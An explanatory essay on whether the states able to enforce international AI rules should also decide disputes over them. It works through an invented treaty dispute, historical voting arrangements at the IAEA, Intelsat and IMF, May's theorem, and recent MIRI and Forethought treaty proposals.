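# Should the states able to enforce AI rules decide disputes over them?

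## What it means to decide a dispute over an international rule

International AI governance is the effort by governments to agree on common rules for building and using artificial intelligence. Governments that agree on a rule will eventually disagree about what it requires or whether someone has broken it. No world government exists to settle these disputes, so the treaty has to specify who decides. Some people would leave the decision to the states that would have to enforce it, since a ruling they reject will have little force. Others prefer a vote in which every state counts equally, or an independent court. Governments faced this choice long before AI, and they have made it differently for trade, money, satellites and nuclear material.

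An invented case helps distinguish the options. Suppose that 40 states sign a treaty on large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. No member may allow a run of more than 10²⁸ arithmetic operations on its territory. One member, Ardenia, accuses another, Belmark, of exceeding the limit. A company in Belmark carried out two runs, which Ardenia estimates at about 6 × 10²⁷ operations each. Ardenia says the second continued the first, so they count as one run of about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations. Belmark answers that the runs were separate projects and that Ardenia has overestimated both. All 40 members vote on whether Belmark broke the treaty, and they split 20 to 20. A proposal to stop selling advanced chips to Belmark then gets 24 votes to 16, but the treaty requires two thirds for that, or 27 votes. Three of the 40 members make nearly all the chips, so a ban would have little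 effect without them.

### Four decisions in one dispute

"Deciding the dispute" over Belmark could mean any of these:

- Making a rule. The members set the limit at 10²⁸ operations, or later amend the treaty so that linked runs count as one.
- Interpreting it. Do the existing words "a run" already cover two runs when one builds on the other?
- Finding a breach. Someone has to establish how many operations the company used and whether the second run started from the first model, and then say whether those facts break the rule.
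- Choosing the response, which might be a warning, an inspection, a chip ban or nothing.

In practice these overlap. If the members read "a run" broadly after the event, Belmark will complain that they have made a new rule and called it an interpretation. And a member that fears an expensive chip ban has a reason to vote that there was no breach, whatever it thinks of the evidence. The chip makers have the strongest reason, because they would lose the sales.

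Governments have often given the four jobs to different people. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states are not secretly building nuclear weapons, and report to a board of 35 governments. If the board believes a state is in breach, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council, but the agency itself has no power to act against the state, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey by the research group Forethought. Under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), an official interpretation of members' obligations needs the support of three quarters of the members. A particular trade dispute goes to a small panel that decides by majority, and its ruling stands unless all the members, including the winner, agree to reject it.

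So a good claim to one of these jobs is not automatically a claim to the others. The three chip makers can fairly say that nobody should order them to give up sales without their agreement, but that makes them no better placed to judge how many operations a company in Belmark used.

### Enforcement without a world government

Inside a country, the police can enforce a court's judgment. Between countries, enforcement means that some states punish another for disobeying. They can shut its goods out of their markets, cut its banks off from theirs, refuse to sell it technology, or use force. Many of these measures are called sanctions. Enforcing states are the states able to take such measures. Deciding authority is the right to settle a dispute when the members of a body disagree, and it need not belong to the enforcing states.

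*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) models which voting rule works best when nobody can force the losers to comply. Its sovereign countries follow a collective decision only if that serves them better than defying the vote. Unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Any state that stood to lose from a decision would have blocked it, so the decisions that pass need little enforcement. A majority can bind a minority only where the outvoted states value future cooperation more than what they would gain by defying the vote now. In the model, majority rule is more likely in groups whose members mostly want the same things.

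This is a better argument for requiring unanimity to make rules than to police them. If all 40 members had to agree that a rule had been broken, Belmark could veto a finding against itself.

In *Abiding by the Vote*, Schneider and Slantchev (2013) start from the even weaker assumption that states are bound neither by the result nor by their own votes, and that supporters and opponents of an action can both spend resources to get their way. Voting then lets states communicate what they want before anyone commits money or force. They identify two types of organisation that could produce coercion from within, and neither is better in every case.

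### What "breaking a tie" can mean

A proposal that the enforcing states should "break ties" may refer to different powers. A casting vote lets its holder settle an exact tie, either by voting only then or by voting a second time. Deadlock-breaking authority is the right to decide whenever a body fails to reach the majority its rules require, whether or not the vote is tied. A veto lets one member block a decision but not impose one. A rule that a divided membership may do nothing until the enforcing states agree can also be described as tie-breaking, but it gives those states a veto.

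The votes on Belmark show how far apart these powers are. The last row adds a more lopsided vote for comparison.

| Vote | Casting vote | Deadlock-breaking authority | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, 20 to 20, majority needed | Settles it | Settles it | Adds nothing, since the motion has already failed |
| Chip ban, 24 to 16, 27 needed | No effect | Settles it | Adds nothing, since the motion has already failed |
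| Chip ban, 30 to 10, 27 needed | No effect | No effect | Stops the ban |

If all 40 members vote yes or no under a two-thirds rule, neither side has the 27 votes it needs when there are between 14 and 26 yes votes. A state with a casting vote can act only in a tie, which is one of these 13 possible results, while a state with deadlock-breaking authority can act in all of them.

Intelsat, the organisation that ran the global communications satellite system from 1964, had a deadlock rule of this kind. Members' votes depended on their telephone traffic, and the United States was guaranteed just over half. For 14 key decisions, if the members were not unanimous, the United States needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes, which meant some European support. After 60 days without agreement, the extra share fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including the budget, contracts and launches.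 Forethought notes that the United States could get 8.5% without any European member.

A veto, by contrast, lets a single member block a decision. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have the best-known vetoes, but every member of the military alliance NATO has one. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recounts how Turkey used its veto in March 2011. France wanted political control of the air campaign over Libya to stay outside NATO, and Turkey responded by blocking the alliance's planning. Turkey could not use its veto to stop the French, British and American strikes, which had already begun.

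### The main voting rules

Five rules cover most of what international organisations do:

- Unanimity: every member must agree, as in NATO.
- Majority: more than half of the votes are enough, and each member has one. The UN General Assembly settles ordinary questions this way, though its resolutions do not bind states.
- Supermajority: the threshold is higher than half. The World Health Organization asks for two thirds on budgets and on amendments to its constitution.
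- Weighted voting: members have unequal numbers of votes, usually by contribution or economic size, as in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis.
- Double majority: a decision needs a majority in each of two separately counted groups or measures. The Council of the European Union is the main example.

The IMF shows how much can depend on the details. Each member pays in a quota, and its votes follow largely from the quota. Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, give the current formula:

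(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Openness is the volume of a country's payments to and from abroad, variability is how much its foreign income and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent narrows the gaps a little, so a country 100 times as large as another on every measure gets a quota about 79 times as large. Members share a further 5.5% of all votes equally. The United States has 16.5% of the votes. The biggest decisions need 85%, and the other members together have only 83.5%, so the United States can block these decisions alone, even without a clause granting it a veto.

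A double majority is meant to stop either a majority of states or the largest states from deciding alone. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) discusses a version in which votes are counted once with all states equal and once by weight, and a proposal must win both counts. The EU Council normally requires the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Under that rule, the 24 members who want a chip ban on Belmark would pass the first test, with 60% of the membership, but would fail the second if the other 16 held more than 35% of the population.

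Many organisations rarely vote and instead decide by consensus, which is less demanding than unanimity. Payton (2010), in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*, quotes the WTO's definition, under which consensus exists if no member present formally objects, so a member can stay silent without blocking a decision. Roughly three quarters of General Assembly resolutions passed without a vote when Payton wrote. At the IMF, the chair sums up "a sense of the meeting", which in practice means a position whose supporters could win a weighted vote. Payton argues that states bargain with the formal voting rule in mind because they know who would win if someone called for a vote, so the rule still matters even where it is rarely used.

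### From unanimity to majority and weighted voting

Early diplomatic practice rested on sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have equal standing whatever their size or power, and on the idea that no state could be bound without its consent, which meant decisions had to be unanimous. *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (Zamora, 1980) treats the two ideas as tied together. When the League of Nations covenant was being drafted after the First World War, the British delegate Lord Robert Cecil still held that "all international decisions must by the nature of things be unanimous".

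In 1804 the commission for navigation on the Rhine gave its members unequal votes for choosing its chief inspector, apparently the first case of weighted voting in an international organisation. The technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries adopted majority rule. Their work was narrow, and the experts who staffed them minded being outvoted less than diplomats did. After the First World War, commodity trade organisations began to weight votes by exports and imports. In 1944 governments founded the IMF and the World Bank with votes tied to economic strength. The UN Charter of 1945, by contrast, declared sovereign equality a founding principle and gave each state one vote in the General Assembly.

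Developing countries, by then a majority of the world's states, opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. After failing to get equal votes in a new UN fund for agriculture in 1976, they promised to "continue to fight" for them in every international forum.

Whether equal standing implies equal votes has long been disputed. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, then head of the UN's cultural agency UNESCO, compared states to citizens and argued that the richest country should have one vote, just as the richest person does. The Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo had attacked that analogy in 1945, when he calculated that equal votes for states gave one Icelander the voting power of 1,120 Americans. If people are equal, states of different sizes should not have equal votes. But this is an argument for weighting votes by population, which Payton points out would have given India, Indonesia and Brazil more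 votes than Britain or France. It does not justify extra votes for wealth or military strength. Zamora concedes this and explains those extra votes as a practical necessity, since governments gradually came to believe that their organisations would not function without them. The case for giving enforcing states more say is also practical, so it depends on evidence about what works.

Majority voting is now the most common voting rule in intergovernmental organisations. Blake and Payton collected the founding rules of 266 such organisations created between 1944 and 2005. About 45% chose majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. These shares simplify how the organisations make decisions, because Blake and Payton recorded only the rule each organisation's highest body used for regular business and counted consensus as unanimity.

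For thinking about AI, the features that predict each voting rule are more useful than the totals. Being a bank or fund raised the estimated probability of weighted voting by 76 percentage points, and having a great power among the founders raised it by 8. A focus on security raised the probability of unanimity by 48 points. Larger organisations were less likely to use unanimity. The chance was around one half for an ordinary organisation with about five founders, and close to zero above 40 founders. A treaty like the one in the example, with a security purpose and 40 members that include great powers, has features associated with all three rules, so past practice does not point to a single one.

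### The cost of deciding and the risk of being outvoted

*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes 2014) describes the tradeoff states face when they choose how many votes a decision requires. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to get enough votes, plus the good proposals that fail for lack of them. Exploitation costs are the losses that a winning coalition can impose on everyone else. Requiring more votes raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs, and the best threshold is the one that minimizes their sum.

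If 30 of the same 40 treaty members each gain one unit from a proposal and the other 10 each lose two, the group gains 10 units overall. Under a unanimity rule, the proposal fails unless the winners compensate the losers, and even a member that gains can hold out for a payment. Under simple majority rule, a proposal that gives 21 members one unit each and takes three from each of the other 19 passes, even though the group loses 36 units.

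Some evidence suggests that needing wide agreement makes organisations less effective. In a survey of about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, summarised by Forethought, delegates whose organisations decide by consensus rated their organisations as worse at solving problems. The survey measured delegates' opinions rather than the organisations' results. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that clauses allowing members to leave are more common where decisions go by majority or weighted vote. They interpret the right to leave as insurance against exploitation for weak states that fear being outvoted. Such a right would weaken a limit on AI training, because a state that left would no longer be bound by the limit.

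Weighted voting does not escape the trade-off, because it protects the states with many votes and leaves the risk with those that have few. Posner and Sykes find every major system unsatisfactory, and blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the selfishness of great powers. They propose quadratic voting, in which voters buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, but accept that it may be too unusual to adopt soon.

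AI looks like a hard case for two reasons. A training run can be over in months, so a slow decision may come too late to matter. A state that loses the vote may also lose its place in a leading industry.

No treaty like the one Ardenia and Belmark signed exists yet. The main international AI bodies in late 2026 are a UN scientific panel, a UN forum where governments discuss AI, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. None of them can compel a state to do anything.

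## The case for letting the enforcing states decide

Any AI treaty with real penalties would rely on a few governments to impose them. People who think those governments should also make the final decision in disputes give four reasons, usually several at once. This section considers them separately because they justify different powers.

### The burden of acting

Before the San Francisco conference that founded the United Nations in 1945, the great powers had agreed that each permanent member of the Security Council would have a veto. Other delegations at the conference asked how far it would reach. The four sponsoring governments (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) replied on 7 June with a joint statement, which France endorsed. They wrote that the permanent members "could not be expected, in the present condition of the ...", to accept a duty to act on something as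 serious as peace and security because of a decision they had not agreed to.

Written out, the argument is short:

- Enforcing a decision costs money, trade and sometimes lives, and most of the cost falls on a few states.
- No state should have to bear such a cost because of a decision it opposed.
- So a decision that commits those states to act needs their agreement.

This argument supports a right to refuse. The three chip-making states in the invented treaty could turn down a ban on sales to Belmark. If they wanted a ban and lost the vote, they would bear no burden, so the argument would not justify letting them impose the ban. The sponsors did not ask for the power to impose decisions on their own in 1945 either. The Security Council then had eleven members and needed seven votes to act, so the five permanent members needed the votes of at least two of the other six. The sponsors themselves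 pointed out that five of those six could block a decision by voting together.

The sponsors extended the argument to investigations, where it is much weaker. They said that an inquiry could start a chain of events ending in the use of force, and that the Council could not easily back out halfway, so each of them should have a veto over inquiries as well. But ordering an inquiry demands very little of a great power. The chip makers could let inspectors count the operations in Belmark and still refuse a ban afterwards, though doing so might embarrass them. A veto over the inspection would let them keep everyone else from learning what had happened. The sponsors accepted two limits. No single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, and a state that was party to a dispute had to abstain while the Council sought a peaceful settlement, though it could still vote on enforcement.

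The second premise is also open to challenge, because a state that joins a body knowing that the majority can give it expensive duties has arguably agreed to those duties in advance. Even if the premise holds, a veto is unnecessary, since a treaty could let outvoted states stay out of the enforcement while the others go ahead. Under such a treaty, the finding against Belmark would stand even if the chip ban failed.

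### The price of participation

A limit on AI training would achieve little without the states that make the chips and host the leading companies. If those states refuse to join unless they control the decisions that matter most to them, the only realistic alternative to granting that control is a treaty they ignore. The other states should therefore grant it, since even they may be better off with less say in a treaty that the enforcing states join.

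This argument works only if the state would really stay out of the treaty without the power to decide disputes, and governments have good reason to exaggerate that threat. Even a real threat justifies only the smallest concession that would bring the state in. The argument explains why other states might accept this, but it doesn't show that the state has a right to the power or that anyone has a duty to obey. It therefore doesn't establish normative legitimacy, meaning a right to make rules for others. Supporters can only hope that a treaty with the right members will do enough good to earn some.

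Any state can claim a veto if the treaty would fail without that state. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) notes that the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC supply parts of the chip industry that nobody can currently replace. That gives the Netherlands a claim to a veto, though it is not a great power.

### Someone has to settle it

The legal philosopher John Finnis gives a deeper reason for having someone decide, in the chapter on authority in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). A group that wants to act together can choose a plan either unanimously or by authority, which means letting somebody's decision count for everyone. Unanimity is rare, even among intelligent people who wish each other well, because there are often several reasonable plans and the group can follow only one. Finnis does not think anyone is born with the right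 to rule. He argues that if people will in fact generally follow the decisions of a particular person or body, that person or body can solve the group's problem, and so ordinarily has both the responsibility and the right to do so.

The dispute over the word "run" suits this argument well. It is reasonable to count linked training runs as one or to count them separately, but companies need to know which rule applies. They will probably follow a definition if the three chip makers announce it and refuse to supply anyone who ignores it, but they may not follow a different one announced by the other 37 members. On this view, the chip makers should choose the definition because only their decision would settle the dispute.

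Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to justifying a right to impose, but it depends heavily on favorable facts. A state that controls chips has influence over people who want to buy them, but less over a government that has stockpiled chips or makes its own. If two enforcing states announce opposite definitions, neither definition will be generally followed.

The larger difficulty is that the treaty can partly determine whose rulings people will follow. If the chip makers promised in advance to carry out a court's rulings, companies would have the same reason to follow the court, and on Finnis's reasoning the court would then have the claim to decide disputes. Finnis also ties authority to the good of the whole group, so a state that used its rulings to protect its own sales would weaken its claim to make them. In the same chapter, he uses international custom to show how binding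 rules can emerge without anyone having the authority to make them. The argument establishes that a dispute needs a settlement people will follow, but it supports letting the enforcing states decide only where no court or vote could get the same compliance.

### Special rights for special duties

Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, offered a different defence of great-power privilege in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). For Bull, a great power must have special rights and duties that other states and its own leaders and people recognise, as well as military strength. It has a right to a say in questions that affect the peace and security of the whole international system, and a duty to adjust its policies to help manage that system. Great powers manage the system partly by keeping their quarrels with each other under control and partly by using their power over smaller states.

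The argument for giving some states the authority to decide starts with their duties. These states must take on work that keeps everyone safer, such as avoiding crises, restraining their allies and paying for common institutions, and they cannot do it without more say than others have. If they accept the work and other states recognise the arrangement, they are entitled to the extra say.

These rights come in exchange for duties, so a state that neglects the duties loses the rights. Bull denied that Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were great powers in the proper sense, although both were among the strongest military powers of their time. A state that wanted the last word on AI rules would therefore have to show what duties it was performing in return. An obvious start would be to be the first to accept inspections of its own laboratories. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the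 argument from participation, in which a state earns its privileges by threatening to stay away.

Bull also doubted that great powers could write down the full extent of their special position. Most states hold to the principle of equality, and an explicit hierarchy would provoke more resentment than the international order could bear. So Bull's account can explain why powerful states should lead informally, through consultation and example, but it does little to support a treaty clause that gives them a deciding vote. It also doesn't settle which duties earn which rights, or who judges whether a great power has met its duties.

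### Reserved seats on the nuclear agency's board

The founders of the IAEA faced a similar question in 1956, when a few states held nearly all the nuclear technology. A group of 12 countries worked from an American draft that proposed a board of 16, with ten seats for the main contributors of technical help and nuclear material and six elected by the whole membership. Israel commented that no major organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, Mayhew's (2026) history of the negotiations. Belgium, then a leading source of nuclear raw material, wanted seats for the producers, "without whom there would be no Agency". India replied that if a few industrial countries dominated the board, the result would be "in the atomic age a colonial situation" as bad as any before it. Egypt suggested that countries claiming to be superior in atomic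 energy should have to prove it.

The compromise was a board of 23. Five seats went to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy": the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. Five more went to the most advanced state in each region that had none of those five, and three to other suppliers of material or technical help. The outgoing board chose the members for these 13 seats each year, and the whole membership elected the other ten. The statute (reproduced by PNNL, an American government laboratory) nevertheless bases the agency on the sovereign equality of all its members.

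The advanced states thus got secure seats on the board, where each member has one vote and none has a veto. Italy later explained the bargain, in terms that India welcomed, as a way of combining geographical representation with the need for the most advanced states to take part "directly and continuously". That justification rests on expertise and supplies, and has little to do with the power to punish. The board can withdraw the agency's own help from a state that breaks the rules, and ask for materials and equipment back. Only the Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes, can order UN members to impose sanctions or authorise force. This division follows the burden argument fairly closely, because states vote equally on whether a state has broken the rules, while those that would have to act can veto enforcement.

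The privileged states' share of the board also shrank. In 1969 the United States described the existing arrangement as having "11 de facto permanent members", and Pakistan proposed that only the states with nuclear weapons should keep permanent seats, but its proposal found little support. In 1970 the membership voted 54 to nine, with 13 abstentions, for an amendment that more than doubled the number of elected seats, from the original ten to 22. States chosen by the outgoing board had held 13 of the first 23 seats, and they held 12 of 34 after the change took effect in 1973.

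Selecting states by technical advancement ignores whom they represent. South Africa, then under white minority rule, held the seat for Africa and the Middle East on the first board. African candidates repeatedly failed to win elected seats in the following years. In 1961 Britain proposed inviting two African states to attend without votes, which some members called "second-class membership".

### Votes by use at Intelsat

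Intelsat went much further and gave one state enough votes to settle most questions alone. Its founding treaty, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set each member's votes equal to its share of the costs, which followed its expected use of the system. The American share was 61.0%, compared with 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. The governing committee had to try for unanimity first, but if that failed, a simple majority could decide everything except 14 key decisions. The United States was guaranteed to keep its majority because states that joined later could take at most 17% of the votes between them.

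Estimates of use included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls between the American mainland and Hawaii, Guam or Puerto Rico added to the United States' votes.

Even so, Intelsat fits poorly with the claim that a dominant state will walk away unless it has control. Forethought found that the United States committed itself to an international system before consulting other governments and without much pressure from them. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which imposing a system on everyone else would have spoiled, and it needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their soil. It promised to renegotiate later in return for quick agreement on favourable terms. The United States stayed even though the permanent arrangements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40% and created an assembly where each country had one vote. It had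 already used its early majority to choose the type of satellite, the decision it cared about most, so losing votes later mattered less than it might seem. A government that expected the first few decisions about advanced AI to be the important ones might likewise accept having less control later, or might refuse to give up any at the start.

Intelsat also wasn't set up to punish rule-breakers. Its members were building and running a telephone network, and the United States, as the largest investor, had most of the votes so that it could control the investment. The members intended to settle legal disputes among themselves by arbitration rather than by vote. The treaty called for an impartial tribunal, and in June 1965 they opened an arbitration agreement for signature.

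### A council that starts with two members

Two recent proposals apply these arguments to AI, and both include draft treaty text. The first, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a ten-thousandth of the limit in the Belmark example and low enough to rule out some models that already existed. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, whichever country the site was in.

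An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections, and appoint the head of a technical body that does the daily work. All its "proactive" decisions would need consensus, and without it nothing would change. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

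Scher and colleagues write that power over the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", because no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. They argue that the two together could bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI, or by imposing sanctions where offers failed. Keeping the council small also makes the agreement quicker to change. Since neither government trusts the other, each must be able to check compliance for itself.

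This is mostly the argument from participation, applied to two states whose absence would wreck the treaty. It also partly reflects Bull's exchange, since only council members would pay the regular budget. The consensus rule fits Maggi and Morelli's finding that unanimity works best where nobody can force the losers to comply.

Any member may complain that another has broken the rules. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If that fails, the council can take up the case. If it finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the draft does not require a council member to step aside when it is the one accused. Scher and colleagues do not define "proactive", though a ruling that leads to sanctions presumably counts. If the United States accused China of a secret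 training run, China could then block the ruling, and the United States could do the same in reverse. The council could deal firmly with Belmark but would be stuck in a dispute between its own two members, which is the dispute most likely to destroy the agreement.

Deadlock on the council could also lead to conflict. Under an article on "Protective Actions", any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards, but a finding against a state on the council would presumably need that state's agreement. So if the two leading powers disagreed about the facts, each could act on its own view. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could prevent this, and argue that stating the rules openly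 makes the threat of such action more effective and its abuse less likely.

Other members have little protection. They can suggest amendments, but the council alone decides whether to adopt them. A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be attacked if it later tries to build superintelligence. This goes well past what the burden argument can support, because the power to amend lets the United States and China create duties for everybody else, whereas a veto only spares them from duties they reject. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear agency's board as the model for their council, but ten of the first 23 seats on that board were elected. They do expect the council to grow to include other states with power or particular influence over AI, and they leave its membership to negotiation.

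### A majority for the United States

MIRI's researchers want governments to stop building advanced AI, but Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that they build it together, through an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would promise not to train the most advanced models outside the project and would pay one or more companies to develop them inside it.

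The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips. Votes follow ownership. The United States gets 52% and the other founders share 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries "in good standing", broadly those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. The remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies do not get votes.

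A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions also require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only the two-thirds vote for these decisions. Its list of major decisions includes amendments, enforcement of the project's rules, when to release a model, what values to train into it, and whether a country is in good standing.

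The last two items matter most for disputes. A country that loses its good standing loses all trade related to AI, so this is the project's main punishment. Under the proposal, the United States could not impose it alone but could block it, because the decision requires two thirds and the United States holds 52%. In a case like the accusation against Belmark, the proposal therefore gives the strongest state a veto but not the right to impose a punishment, as the burden argument recommends. That state can impose its decisions on the day-to-day running of the project.

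The author supports the American majority mainly because it is feasible. The United States already leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is a project it controls entirely. Letting it decide most things also makes decisions faster. The introduction to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues more generally that other countries can get most of the benefit of an international project from real influence over a few decisions. Forethought does not currently plan to take the work further, and the author expects many of the details to be wrong.

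The author also concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that this may be the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI. Like Intelsat's first treaty, the arrangement is supposed to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That promise is less reliable than it was in the 1960s, because a state that led the world in satellites still needed other countries' ground stations, whereas a state that controlled AGI might not need other countries at all.

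The proposal backs its votes with other safeguards, whose stated purpose is to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds. Leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted models, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the whole. A voting rule that binds the strongest member also needs a means of enforcement, which the proposal gives to the other founders.

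Both proposals rest mainly on the argument from participation, but they differ on which states are indispensable. A ban fails if anyone able to build the technology stays out, so Scher and colleagues put China on the council from the first day. A joint project needs money, chips and a lead over its rivals, so Forethought's author starts with America's allies and invites China to join later, presuming that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

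## The case for deciding by a majority of states

Under either proposal, most of the world's governments would have to accept AI rules made by a few others. Many of them would rather decide by majority, as the UN General Assembly does. Some defenders of this method argue from the equal standing of states, and others from the people AI affects.

### Equal states and affected people

The first argument rests on sovereign equality, the principle in Article 2(1) of the UN Charter. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. If no state has natural authority over another, none can claim that its opinion about a common rule should count for more. The side with more states should then win, because letting the smaller side win would give each of its members more weight than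 each member of the larger side.

However, equal standing does not by itself justify majority rule, since unanimity also treats states equally and protects their sovereignty better. The Charter's drafters evidently saw no contradiction between Article 2(1) and the vetoes they gave five members in Article 27. So a defender of majority voting has to rely on the consent that states gave when they joined, which justifies binding Belmark but not a state that never joined.

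The second argument starts from a principle that the American political scientist Robert Dahl set out in *After the Revolution?* (1970): all people affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. The principle seems to fit AI well, because a company in one country can release a model that changes jobs, elections and security in a hundred others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres objected in Geneva in July 2026 that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan and without consent".

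The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because nobody can know whom a decision affects until they know what the decision will be. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a consistent version would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything. That looks absurd for most policies, but much less so for rules on the most powerful AI systems.

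A harder problem for defenders of equal votes is that some people have more at stake than others. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), hold that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On that view, the people of the three chip-making states should have extra weight in a vote on a chip ban, and so, awkwardly, should the people of Belmark. The principle also applies to people, but governments cast the votes in international bodies, and some governments do not let their own citizens vote freely.

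In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls imagined representatives of whole peoples choosing principles for international relations without knowing how large or strong their own people are. He argued that they would choose to treat peoples as equals. Defenders of equal votes for states can adapt his reasoning to AI. They can argue that a society could lose its language, laws and institutions to badly governed technology, and that this loss is no smaller for a society of two million than for one of 200 million. But Rawls extended this equality only to peoples with decent institutions, a condition that would exclude some governments in the General Assembly.

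### May's theorem

Kenneth May, an American mathematician, gave an exact reason for preferring majority rule in a 1952 paper, *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Suppose a group has two options, such as "breach" and "no breach". Each voter supports one of them or abstains, and a voting rule turns the votes into a win for one option or a tie. May set four conditions:

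- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats voters alike. If Ardenia and Belmark exchanged votes, the result would stay the same.
- It treats options alike. If every supporter of "breach" switched to "no breach" and the other side did the reverse, the result would reverse too.
- It responds to every change. If "breach" is level or ahead and one voter moves towards it, "breach" wins.

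May proved that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Because the rule must treat voters alike, only the totals matter. If everyone switches sides in a 20 to 20 vote, the totals don't change, so the result can't either. But a rule that treats options alike must also reverse the result, and only a tie is its own reverse. Equal totals must therefore produce a tie. If one voter then moves towards "breach", the last condition makes "breach" the winner, and more votes for it can't undo that. The same reasoning applies to "no breach", so whichever option has more votes wins.

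Other rules break at least one condition. Weighted voting does not treat voters alike. The two-thirds requirement for a chip ban favors one option over the other, since a ban fails with 24 votes for it while "no ban" succeeds with 16.

But a body that has to rule on Belmark must reach a decision even if the vote is tied, and the theorem bears directly on who should break the tie. Any fixed rule that picks a winner from a 20 to 20 vote must favour either an option or a voter. Most bodies favour an option by treating a tied motion as lost, which here would mean that Belmark is not found to have broken the treaty. A rule could instead favour a voter, for example by giving one of the chip makers a casting vote. A coin toss would favour neither, but few governments would accept a random verdict on whether they had broken a treaty.

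Favouring an option is often easier to defend than favouring some voters. Criminal courts lean towards acquittal because punishing the innocent is worse than letting some of the guilty go, and Belmark could ask for the same treatment. But the safer default depends on the question. If the members split evenly over whether to halt a training run that half of them think is dangerous, letting it continue could be the riskier default. Those who want the enforcing states to break ties can reply that a well-placed voter would choose better than any fixed default. May's theorem shows only that they are giving up equal treatment of voters, which they need to justify.

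May's theorem covers only two options at a time, and members choosing a response usually have more. Suppose 14 of the 40 members rank a chip ban first, an inspection second and a warning third. Another 13 rank inspection, warning, ban, and the last 13 rank warning, ban, inspection. A ban beats an inspection by 27 to 13, an inspection beats a warning by 27 to 13, and a warning beats a ban by 26 to 14. Each option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome, even though each vote is fair by May's standard.

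May also assumed that the group already knows who its voters are. Whether they should be states, peoples or individuals is a separate question.

### The 118 states outside the room

Governments and UN officials who want wider control over AI usually cite figures on participation, and rarely mention voting theory. The figures come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body appointed by Guterres. It covers seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the declarations from AI summits in Britain and South Korea. Seven countries had taken part in all seven initiatives, while 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly developing countries, had taken part in none.

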